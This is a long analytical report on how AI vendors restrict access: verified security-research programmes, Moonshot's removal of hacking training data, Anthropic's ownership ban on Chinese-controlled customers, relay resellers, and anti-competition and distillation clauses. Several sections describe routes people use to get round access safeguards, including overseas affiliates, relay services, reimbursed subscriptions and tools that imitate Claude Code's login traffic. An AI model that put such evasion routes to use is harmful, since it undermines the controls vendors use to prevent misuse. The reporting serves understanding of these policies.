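In the October guide, Anthropic gives several grounds for turning an organisation away, including that its main business isn't defence or that a government might compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also "more cautious" about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. A security firm with mostly police clients might therefore be rejected even if the work it describes is permitted.

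Approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that tests a hospital's website, for example, needs separate approval for that service. Its staff must operate Claude themselves and give the hospital only finished results they have reviewed. Anthropic will also consider defensive products that customers can use without directing the model or seeing its raw output, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can write their own prompts. Anthropic has less need to know who a firm's clients are when those clients can't access the model.

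Verified access now works through Microsoft Foundry, Google Cloud and the Claude Platform on AWS. In July, Foundry was the only service from the three big cloud hosts that offered it. According to Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. For now, Bedrock customers can join only if Anthropic has exempted them from its data retention rules, which means nobody has to store their requests. Anthropic presumably trusts these customers for other reasons, but it gives up a means of catching misuse after the fact.

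Anthropic may narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Using the programme to serve customers without approval is also grounds for removal.

### Wrong refusals, bans and the complaints of defenders

Neither company's guide gives a rate of false refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers block one legitimate request in ten or one in ten thousand. Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake and acknowledged that approved users might still run into blocks on legitimate work. It offered an appeal form. OpenAI's support staff take reports of wrongly blocked requests, but they can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

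OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected individuals from Blue and told them to apply again. It apologised but did not say how many accounts were affected. The fault had presumably let some people in without a proper check, since OpenAI would otherwise have had little reason to remove them.

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total doesn't show whether any verified user has lost access for an attack. It includes scams, covert influence operations and state repression as well as hacking, and one network can have many accounts.

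Single requests are weak evidence of misuse, as OpenAI's account of an operation involving Korean-language malware shows. The users asked for help with browser extensions and cryptocurrency wallets, among other things. Many of the requests fell into what OpenAI calls the "gray zone" and could have come from any programmer. OpenAI disabled all the accounts and found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities beyond what was already publicly available. Catching such a group requires a review of the whole account, because better classifiers alone would not be enough.

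Defenders complain that the restrictions bind them but not attackers. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief. Lambert was welcoming his company's admission to Anthropic's programme, so his complaint was mainly about the time before it was admitted. Criminals face the same blocks when they use Claude or ChatGPT, but they can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model.

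How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute found recent open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The restrictions on closed models may give defenders a few months' head start, provided they can get verified quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews.

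### Small firms and freelancers

Verification also favours applicants that already have paperwork. A large company can prove its security programme to Anthropic with a section of its annual report or an audit certificate, and it probably has controlled devices, background checks and a compliance department. A freelance tester may be just as skilled but have none of these. Individuals cannot get Red Team Access from Anthropic or apply for Red at OpenAI, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

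SecurityBrief suggests that participating could let large banks and security vendors shape how AI security tools are governed before the tools become common. The participants OpenAI has named include US Bank and the security company Zscaler.

OpenAI replies that its programme "should reflect the breadth" of the people doing defensive work, including nonprofits and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. It offers selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its security tools. Anthropic has announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and lets maintainers and individual bug hunters apply for Defense Access. It also accepted Cantina, which has raised $16.5 million and has far fewer resources than a bank.

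Anthropic's evidence rules are easier for small firms to meet than the objection suggests. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability, which a skilled firm of any size can earn. Without that credit or an accreditation, it needs at least a year in business, two certified testers and recent proof of work for a client. It still has to meet the security requirements, which cost a two-person firm proportionally more than they cost a bank.

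The vendors' reply is therefore fairly convincing for defensive work. It is less convincing for penetration testing, where an individual without a company can't apply. There is a case for caution, since a dishonest tester can do real damage with these tools, and a company with a reputation and assets has more to lose than an individual. But excluding individuals makes size part of the test of trust, which is what the critics object to.

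### Moonshot removes the training material

The developer of an open-weight model can't verify the people who run it or withdraw their access later. Refusals offer little protection either. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in tests by the British and American governments, the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

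For K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to limit hacking skill itself. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had seen hacking ability rise as it trained the model further. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

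It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In the test, the model had three attempts to write a working exploit, given a short hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw. The programs included the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
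| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version that kept the material scored about 57 percentage points higher than K3, and the released model still scored about 48 points higher. Roughly five-sixths of the improvement therefore came from something other than the material Moonshot removed. The most likely source is better programming ability in general, since understanding a program well enough to repair it also involves knowing a good deal about how to break it.

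The experiment probably understates how far the skill can be separated. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it could keep whatever K3 had already learned about security. Removing the material from the start of training might have a larger effect, but it would cost much more. K3's results also suggest that hacking skill does not rise in step with other abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible, because a model trained on the answers of American models would learn little about exploits if those models had refused to write them.

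It's also unclear how the removal affected other skills. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That rules out a collapse in programming ability. Measuring any smaller loss would require the coding score of the version without the removal, but the published comparison covers only hacking.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the 9.5-point difference matters more than its size suggests, because the released model scores below DeepSeek's on this test and the other version would have scored above it. The removal applies equally to the hospital's tester and the criminal. Neither has to prove anything to Moonshot, and both still get a model that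 solves four-fifths of the tasks.

Moonshot argues that this is useful to defenders, especially for checking old software that rarely gets a security review. It adds that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. However, that limit rises whenever the closed models improve, so Moonshot can then release a model that is better at hacking without breaking its own rule.

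## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and the resale of access

Unlike Moonshot, which cannot choose who downloads Kimi, Anthropic can choose who uses Claude. Since September 2025 it has refused companies controlled from China, wherever they operate and whatever they want the model for. The ban applies equally to a Chinese-owned firm in London that wants help writing hotel descriptions and a missile designer in Beijing. To apply it, Anthropic needs to know who owns a customer, which it can seldom tell from an account, especially one held by a reseller.

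### From location to ownership

Anthropic at first restricted Claude by location. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) allowed use only in the countries and regions it supported, and the clause did not restrict customers by ownership. In July 2025, Anthropic still offered Claude.ai only to customers "physically located" in a supported region. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not use Anthropic's commercial services.

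A Chinese group could get round this by buying Claude through a subsidiary that was registered and had its address in Singapore. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites the Financial Times as reporting that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries there acquire American technology this way.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars organisations that are controlled through their ownership from an unsupported region, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who focuses on the AI industry, called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company.

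Because the announcement uses the word "includes", a majority stake is only one way to fall under the ban. A Chinese company that holds 45% of a customer's shares and can appoint its board would also seem to control it. An equal joint venture does not exceed the 50% threshold, so whether the ban covers it depends on who runs it. A company headquartered in Beijing cannot buy Claude even if most of its shareholders are American.

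The ban binds customers through the Supported Regions Policy, which Anthropic includes in both its commercial terms and its consumer terms for individual subscribers. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), the ban also covers access through cloud platforms.

The 2025 announcement mentioned only companies as majority owners, but the current wording also includes individuals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the policy applies if people or organisations in an unsupported region own a majority stake or have control. The policy therefore clearly covers a Singapore firm wholly owned by one investor in Shanghai, whereas in 2025 Anthropic would have had to rely on the announcement's general wording on control.

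Kommersant and other Russian media presented the November 2026 version as stricter. Meduza replied in *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) that the rule dated from the previous year, and found that the May and November lists of supported countries were identical. According to Meduza, the policy also bars employees of a company registered in an unsupported region from using Claude even if they work elsewhere, which the 2025 announcement did not mention.

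### Two ownership examples

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the London firm. One way to measure the Shenzhen company's indirect stake is to multiply the two percentages, which gives 36%, below the threshold. The other way is to look at who has control. The Shenzhen company can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the London firm's other owners, so the full 60% counts as Chinese.

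Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30% of a firm in Berlin, and its German founders own the other 40%. Neither Chinese company has a majority, but together they own 60%.

| Method of counting | London firm (60% of 60%) | Berlin firm (30% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply along the chain, take each owner separately | 36%, outside the 50% test | 30% each, outside |
| Multiply along the chain, add Chinese owners together | 36%, outside | 60%, inside |
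| Follow control, take each owner separately | 60%, inside | 30% each, outside |
| Follow control, add Chinese owners together | 60%, inside | 60%, inside |

Under the published text, Anthropic would almost certainly refuse the London firm. The word "indirectly" means that ownership through a holding company still counts, though it leaves open how to calculate the indirect stake. But the ban covers control in general, and the Shenzhen company controls the London firm whatever that stake works out to be.

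It is unclear whether the ban covers the Berlin firm. The plural in "owned by companies" allows Anthropic to add the two stakes together, but people also use the plural to mean owners in general, and the founders may well run the firm without asking either investor. But the announcement refers to control from a jurisdiction rather than by a single owner, and Anthropic worries that the Chinese state can compel companies, as it could compel both investors at once. That slightly favours adding the stakes, but a careful lawyer would tell the firm to ask Anthropic.

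The US Treasury has settled both points in its sanctions guidance. It adds up the stakes of all sanctioned owners, and it follows a chain of holdings of 50% or more without multiplying the percentages. Anthropic could settle the same points for its own ban by adding two sentences.

### Reasons, costs and objections

Anthropic's main argument for the ban is that the law can force companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It fears that such companies could use Claude to build products that end up serving military and intelligence services, or use distillation to improve their own models and then compete with American companies.

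Anthropic restricts access by ownership rather than by use because a rule about use relies on the customer's promise, and a customer under legal compulsion may be unable to keep it. This argument is weaker when the customer has little that a state would want, as with the hotel descriptions. The argument about competition is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of the American companies the ban would protect.

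An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

The most obvious objection is that the ban covers firms whose only link to the Chinese state is where their shareholders are based. The announcement offers these firms no exemption and no way to apply for one. A penetration tester can get more access to Claude by showing certificates and a clean record, but the London firm can qualify only by finding new owners. Anthropic answers that a company's good intentions don't help if the law can compel it. That is a reason to distrust promises, but it doesn't show that the Chinese state would find every majority-owned subsidiary worth compelling. An exemption procedure for low-risk firms would meet much of the objection, though it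 would require more reviews and give front companies more chances to gain access.

Another objection is that the ban helps Chinese developers. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) made this argument about a different event, Anthropic's suspension of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 in response to a US export-control directive. Lo wrote that cutting off non-Americans drew the world's attention to China's open-source alternatives. Fable 5 returned globally on July 1. The argument applies at least as well to a permanent ban, because a firm that loses Claude can download Kimi or Qwen the same day. But Chinese engineers went to some trouble to keep using Claude in 2026, so many of them evidently did not consider the local models a full replacement.

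### What the Financial Times reported about Ant and ByteDance

On July 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant, were still getting access to Claude, a few weeks after Anthropic had accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a large distillation campaign. According to a summary of the report in Hong Kong Economic Journal, *Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026), Ant and others reached tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, through cloud providers and overseas affiliates.

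Five employees of ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, said it did not itself help them get Claude but had begun reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions in 2026. The Hong Kong newspaper's summary includes a response from Anthropic but none from Ant or ByteDance, so the claims about both companies come from unnamed people.

*Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan, also discusses relay services, which resell access to models through their own accounts. According to Xinzhiyuan, large companies rarely use these services because they don't want to expose their code and business plans to the operator.

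| Route | Who holds the account | What would reveal the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas affiliate | A company in a supported country | Its ownership records |
| Cloud account | A customer of the cloud host | The host's customer records, then ownership records |
| Reimbursed personal subscription | An individual | The user's location or employer |
| Relay service | The reseller | Unusual traffic, and the reseller's own customer list |

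Before September 2025, an overseas affiliate could argue that it complied with the country-based rule. After that, a majority-owned affiliate of Ant could no longer rely on that argument, whether it bought access from Anthropic or through a cloud host. The rules are harder to apply to reimbursed subscriptions. A ByteDance engineer in Beijing breaks the location rule no matter who pays. An engineer in Singapore is in a supported country, but on Meduza's account of the policy, working for a company registered in China is enough to exclude him. Read literally, this bars even personal use, such as planning a family holiday, on a subscription he pays for himself. Anthropic presumably means the restriction to cover work for the employer.

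Anthropic replied that it forbids anyone to use Claude, or help others use it, in unsupported regions. Xinzhiyuan also quotes Anthropic as saying it is the only frontier AI company that explicitly bans sales to companies controlled from restricted regions, including their subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic promised to keep updating its detection systems with its partners and to close the accounts it identified.

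### Detection and bans

Anthropic had already been looking for such users. Xinzhiyuan reports that it blocked bank cards issued in restricted regions and suspicious network addresses. A security researcher, Adnane Khan, also found a hidden check that had been in Claude Code since an April release. If a user had set Claude Code to send requests through an address other than Anthropic's, the program read the computer's time zone. When the time zone matched certain regions, it marked each request with barely noticeable changes to the punctuation around the date. An Anthropic employee confirmed the finding, described the check as an experiment from March, and said the next release would remove it.

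The check was a reasonable way to find relay customers in China, but users had reason to complain that nobody had told them about it. It was also of little use for enforcing the ownership rule, because the London firm's computers are on London time and nothing in its requests shows a link to Shenzhen. To find the parent company, Anthropic would have to look up the firm's shareholders or require the firm to declare them.

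From late June to early July, Anthropic closed many accounts in the affected regions without warning, including team accounts, according to Xinzhiyuan. Xinzhiyuan points out that violating Claude's terms is normally a breach of contract, not a crime, so Anthropic can do little more than close the account. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid customers to give access to anyone excluded by US export or sanctions law, and customers who break that rule could face more serious consequences.

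Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026, and may ask for a government document and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can lead to a check. In October, individual users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they showed Russian documents. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, and Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason for the closures.

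The policy, as Meduza and EconoTimes describe it, does not exclude people by nationality. Chinese passport holders' experiences suggest that Anthropic does not decide on nationality alone either. Some said Anthropic approved them and later closed their accounts, in one case after a second review on November 12, while others passed the check and kept their accounts. A passport may have counted alongside other signs, such as a past login from Moscow or Shanghai. Anthropic could clarify this by telling people why it closed their accounts. By November 12 it had not published the number of checks or closures, so outsiders cannot tell how often it makes the wrong decision.

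### What the buyers of resold access receive

Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that some relay services charge 5% to 30% of the official rate and attributes the low prices to pools of low-cost accounts. Some access may also be stolen, as Microsoft alleged in a lawsuit over its Azure service. Huxiu also describes b.ai, a relay owned by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. It has more than two million users and accepts anonymous payments, so even the reseller may not know who its customers are.

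Researchers use these services too. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code that accompanied papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 used what the paper calls a shadow API, a service that sells access with its own credentials, gets around regional limits and does not document where it sends requests. The team then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found a total of 17 services, used in 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

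Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at three of the services, 24 endpoints in all. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints failed this test. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4, a small Chinese open-weight model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions from a medical exam correctly through Google's own API, but only 37% on average through the three services.

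In four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller has no reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for, so some of these results may be fingerprinting errors or careless routing rather than fraud. The fingerprinting method was right 96% of the time when the researchers tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves.

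Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models at 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price. The researchers chose factual questions that the real model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, then compared each relay's score with the official API's.

Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official service differed from it on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a warning. A difference also does not prove that a relay substituted another model, because a relay can also alter the instructions or settings.

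The billing results are easier to interpret. Vendors charge by the token, a short piece of text. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API, and Wu and colleagues could confirm that one of them charged for the extra tokens. A request may therefore not be cheap even when the price per token is low. Four relays also returned instructions to use outside tools when the request had switched tools off, though none did so in the second round.

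Wu and colleagues included only services that had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States, so their figures are weak evidence about relays aimed at buyers in China. Zhang and colleagues come closer to that market, since most of the researchers who wrote the papers they found worked in places such as China, but they tested no Claude models. Nobody has measured how often buyers in China who pay a relay for Claude actually get Claude.

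### What an authorised reseller must pass on

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to "resell the Services except as expressly approved by Anthropic", or to help anyone else do so. The same terms allow customers to build Claude into products for their own users. A firm may therefore sell a transcript-sorting program that runs on Claude, but it needs permission to sell bare access to the model. The terms do not define reselling, so it is unclear whether a chat app that forwards whatever its users type would count.

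An authorised reseller can't offer looser terms than Anthropic's. Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who get Claude through "cloud providers and authorized resellers". The terms that Carahsoft passes on to US government buyers bind them and their users to the usage policy, the Supported Regions Policy and the terms for particular services. Software firms also pass the rules on to their own customers. Knack (2026), which sells a tool for building business applications, lists Anthropic's policy on supported countries among the terms for its AI features.

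This puts the ownership rule in every contract along the chain but doesn't require sellers to check who owns their customers. A small software firm that sells to the Berlin company has probably never asked who the company's shareholders are. An unauthorised relay doesn't pass any of the terms on to its customers. Anthropic sees only the relay's account, so it has to find and close that account to stop any of those customers.

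### OpenAI's rule and the route through Microsoft

OpenAI also keeps China off its list of supported countries, and warns that using or reselling its API from an unsupported country may lead to suspension. But if Anthropic is right that no other frontier company has an explicit ownership ban, the London firm with a parent in Shenzhen can buy from OpenAI as long as its engineers are in London.

OpenAI has set more detailed rules for resellers. Platforms now need its approval to pass on direct access, and they must match its safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with it, according to Jiemian News' *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026). Huxiu takes coordinated enforcement to mean that a user banned from one platform should not be able to move to another. An anonymous service such as b.ai would then have to identify its users or stop selling GPT.

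Huxiu also speculates that OpenAI didn't ban relays because they reach customers OpenAI can't easily serve, take on small and risky accounts, and can watch for distillation. The arrangement gives OpenAI a company it can hold responsible for checking users, which closing accounts would not. This works only if relays have enough legitimate business to want approval, and a relay that depends on selling access through pooled accounts at a tenth of the official price probably doesn't.

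When OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said that its Azure OpenAI Service had not changed and that eligible customers in China could still use models it ran outside the country. Those customers could therefore have a valid contract with Microsoft for models that OpenAI would not sell them directly. Azure now offers Claude too, but Anthropic's ownership rule applies there, so Microsoft may have to refuse Claude to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that can buy GPT from it.

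## Bans on building competing products and models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all restrict customers from using a model to compete with its vendor. These rules mainly protect the vendor's business, although Anthropic also gives safety reasons for its own. They are hard to interpret because a general-purpose model can do part of the work of almost any software product.

### Three versions of the clause

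Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", or from helping anyone else do so. AWS repeats the clause for customers who buy Claude through Bedrock.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bars customers from using output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A customer can therefore build a rival chat app on OpenAI's API, provided it doesn't develop a rival model. The agreement makes exceptions for training models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as customers keep them in-house, and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its service. An older contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, had the same ban and exceptions.

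Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* similarly forbid using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services", and ConductAtlas found the restriction still in place in May 2026. Google was stricter in March 2023, when its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* forbade customers to "develop machine learning models or related technology" at all. Read literally, that barred a student from getting help fitting a simple predictive model for a statistics exercise.

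xAI has changed its approach more than once. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses barred customers from developing anything "similar to or competitive with any Service". The company is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, drops that clause from its general restrictions. It instead forbids customers to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" on outputs unless their order form allows it. Whether the trained system competes with Grok, the company's chatbot, makes no difference.

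xAI used to list distillation and developing competing models or services among its prohibited uses for consumers. The consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) leaves the details to the company's acceptable use policy.

Companies that build on these models write similar clauses. Cognition, for example, makes the coding agent Devin, and its *Enterprise Terms of Service* forbid both building competing products and any AI training on output without written approval.

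### When almost any software competes

Anthropic's ban is the hardest to apply. Claude can answer customers, draft contracts, check code for security flaws and summarise medical records, so a company that sells software for any of these tasks arguably competes with Claude. But the same terms let customers build products on Claude, which is compatible with the ban only if "competing" has a narrow meaning, and the terms don't define the word.

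Anthropic states in its terms that the word "including" is not limiting, so the ban isn't confined to AI models, even though they are the main example in the clause. Under the terms, neither side counts as the drafter. This weakens the argument, normally open to a customer, that a court should read unclear wording against the company that wrote it.

The ban also covers more as Anthropic adds products. A firm that built a security scanner on Claude in 2025 could have been competing with Claude Security a year later without changing its product. The same could have happened to a firm selling prior-authorisation software when Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare. A customer deciding what to build would have to guess what Anthropic will sell next. OpenAI's customers have less of this problem because they can keep selling a security scanner as long as they haven't developed a competing model.

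Anthropic sells Claude to companies that compete with it. Cursor, for example, is a code editor that competes with Claude Code and offers Claude alongside other developers' models. Anthropic evidently doesn't treat every competing product as a reason to end a contract.

Either Anthropic or the customer can terminate their contract without cause, and Anthropic only has to give 30 days' notice. The non-compete clause lets Anthropic act faster by suspending the customer.

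### Four examples

A firm might sell shops a customer-service bot that passes each question to the vendor's model. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI allow this because the firm trains nothing. Anthropic almost certainly allows it too, although a strict reader could say that the bot competes with Claude. SpaceXSI outright forbids the firm from saving the model's replies and training its own language model on them to cut costs. OpenAI appears to forbid this too. Its exception for classifiers doesn't cover a model that writes text, and a model that replaces purchases from OpenAI looks like a competitor even if the firm never sells it separately.

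Under Anthropic's wording, a coding tool that calls Claude to write and test code competes with Claude Code. OpenAI's clause allows the tool but could prohibit some of the work people do with it. Code is output, so an AI company that runs code written by ChatGPT to train a rival chatbot is using output to develop a competing model, even if the training data contains nothing that ChatGPT wrote.

An online shop might ask a model to label 20,000 reviews as positive or negative, then train a small classifier on the labels. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to use outputs to build sentiment analysis tools, content categorisation systems and other models that don't compete with Claude. But the same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", which is how the shop uses the labels. Anthropic presumably means this line to cover only competing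 models, since otherwise it would forbid what the page allows a few lines earlier.

OpenAI allows the classifier if the shop keeps it. If the shop sells it, the exception no longer applies, and permission depends on whether the classifier competes with anything OpenAI offers. A filter for abusive comments might compete, because OpenAI has a moderation service. SpaceXSI forbids the classifier unless the order form permits it, even though a review sorter doesn't compete with Grok.

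In the last example, a university publishes 50,000 questions with a model's answers so that others can study the model's mistakes. The university isn't training a model, but Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competitor, and SpaceXSI forbids them to permit third parties to train on outputs. A licence that lets anyone use the dataset for any purpose would seem to break SpaceXSI's rule. Whether it breaks Anthropic's probably depends on whether the university meant to help a competitor.

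| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service bot that calls the model | Allowed in practice, unclear on paper | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coding tool that calls the model | Competes with Claude Code, but often tolerated | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Review classifier trained on the model's labels | Allowed by its guidance | Allowed if kept in-house | Allowed unless it competes with Google's services | Forbidden unless the order form permits it |
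| Public dataset of answers | Risky if it helps others build rivals | Not clearly covered | Not clearly covered | Forbidden if it permits others to train |

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic's decisions about particular companies suggest that it cares more about who the customer is than about what the product does. The start-up Windsurf made a code editor that offered Claude among other models. In spring 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. In June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut nearly all of the company's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. Users could still connect their own Anthropic API keys.

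Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that the company was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. The shortage may have been real, but Anthropic continued to supply Cursor, which made a similar product. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. Windsurf had competed with Claude Code throughout, so the relevant change was its expected owner. The decision to restrict Windsurf's access resembles Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, except that no published ownership rule covered OpenAI.

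On August 1, 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also broken Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models is standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

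This exception is sensible, because outsiders learn something when companies test one another's models. But the permitted work is hard to separate from the prohibited work. An engineer who finds that Claude handles a certain bug better than GPT has run a benchmark, and has also learned what to improve in GPT. Using Claude to write the code for a new GPT model is a much clearer breach, because the customer is then building a competing model with it.

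xAI's staff were one step further away. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that they used Claude through Cursor until Anthropic cut them off in January 2026. Cursor was the direct customer, so the rule reached xAI as an end user. It could do so only because someone could recognise xAI's staff among Cursor's users. Engineers who used personal accounts would have been harder to find.

### Outside tools and subscription logins

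In January 2026, Anthropic also blocked coding tools such as OpenCode from using Claude through a subscriber's login. Individual Claude subscriptions have a fixed monthly price, while the API charges per token. Some outside tools had used subscribers' logins and made their requests look as if they came from Claude Code. Anthropic began rejecting these requests and added the rule to its documentation the following month. The tools could still use Claude with an API key.

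This restriction operates purely at the API level. When a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug through OpenCode, Anthropic forbids the request if it comes through a subscription and accepts it if it comes through the paid API, even though the model, tool, user and purpose are the same. Anthropic only has to identify which program sent the request and which plan it was billed to, not judge whether OpenCode competes with Claude Code, although a tool that imitates Claude Code is harder to identify.

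Anthropic had a reasonable commercial case for the rule. It sets subscription prices on assumptions about how people use its own apps, and it said that imitation caused unusual traffic that was hard to diagnose. Critics could fairly reply that the rule favours Claude Code over rival tools, even though it bans none of them. Someone who programs all day may pay far more by the token than by subscription, so an outside tool has to be much better to be worth the extra cost.

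### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Vendors most want to prevent rivals from making models by distillation. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis from the investment firm Variant, explains that the developer of the "student" model usually sends the "teacher" model a very large number of questions. The developer stores the answers and adjusts the student until it tends to respond in a similar way. The developer never sees the teacher's weights, the numbers set inside the model by training, but saves much of the cost of working out good answers to hard questions or paying experts to write them.

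AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" even while accusing others of misusing it. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they had targeted reasoning, coding and tool use.

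Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total. The figures don't show how much any of the companies' models improved, because a small number of well-chosen answers can teach a model more than a large number of uninformative ones.

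In the passage Fortune quotes, Anthropic alleged a violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Variant reads the accusation more broadly, as a claim that distillation by a competitor is illegal. The regional violation is easier to establish because Anthropic did not sell Claude in China. A Chinese developer who opened an account there under a false name broke the rules even if nobody trained a model on Claude's answers.

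The three companies appear not to have published a detailed rebuttal. Much of the public response came from critics who accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded and stored millions of books. PC Gamer made a similar comparison with Anthropic's use of copyrighted data.

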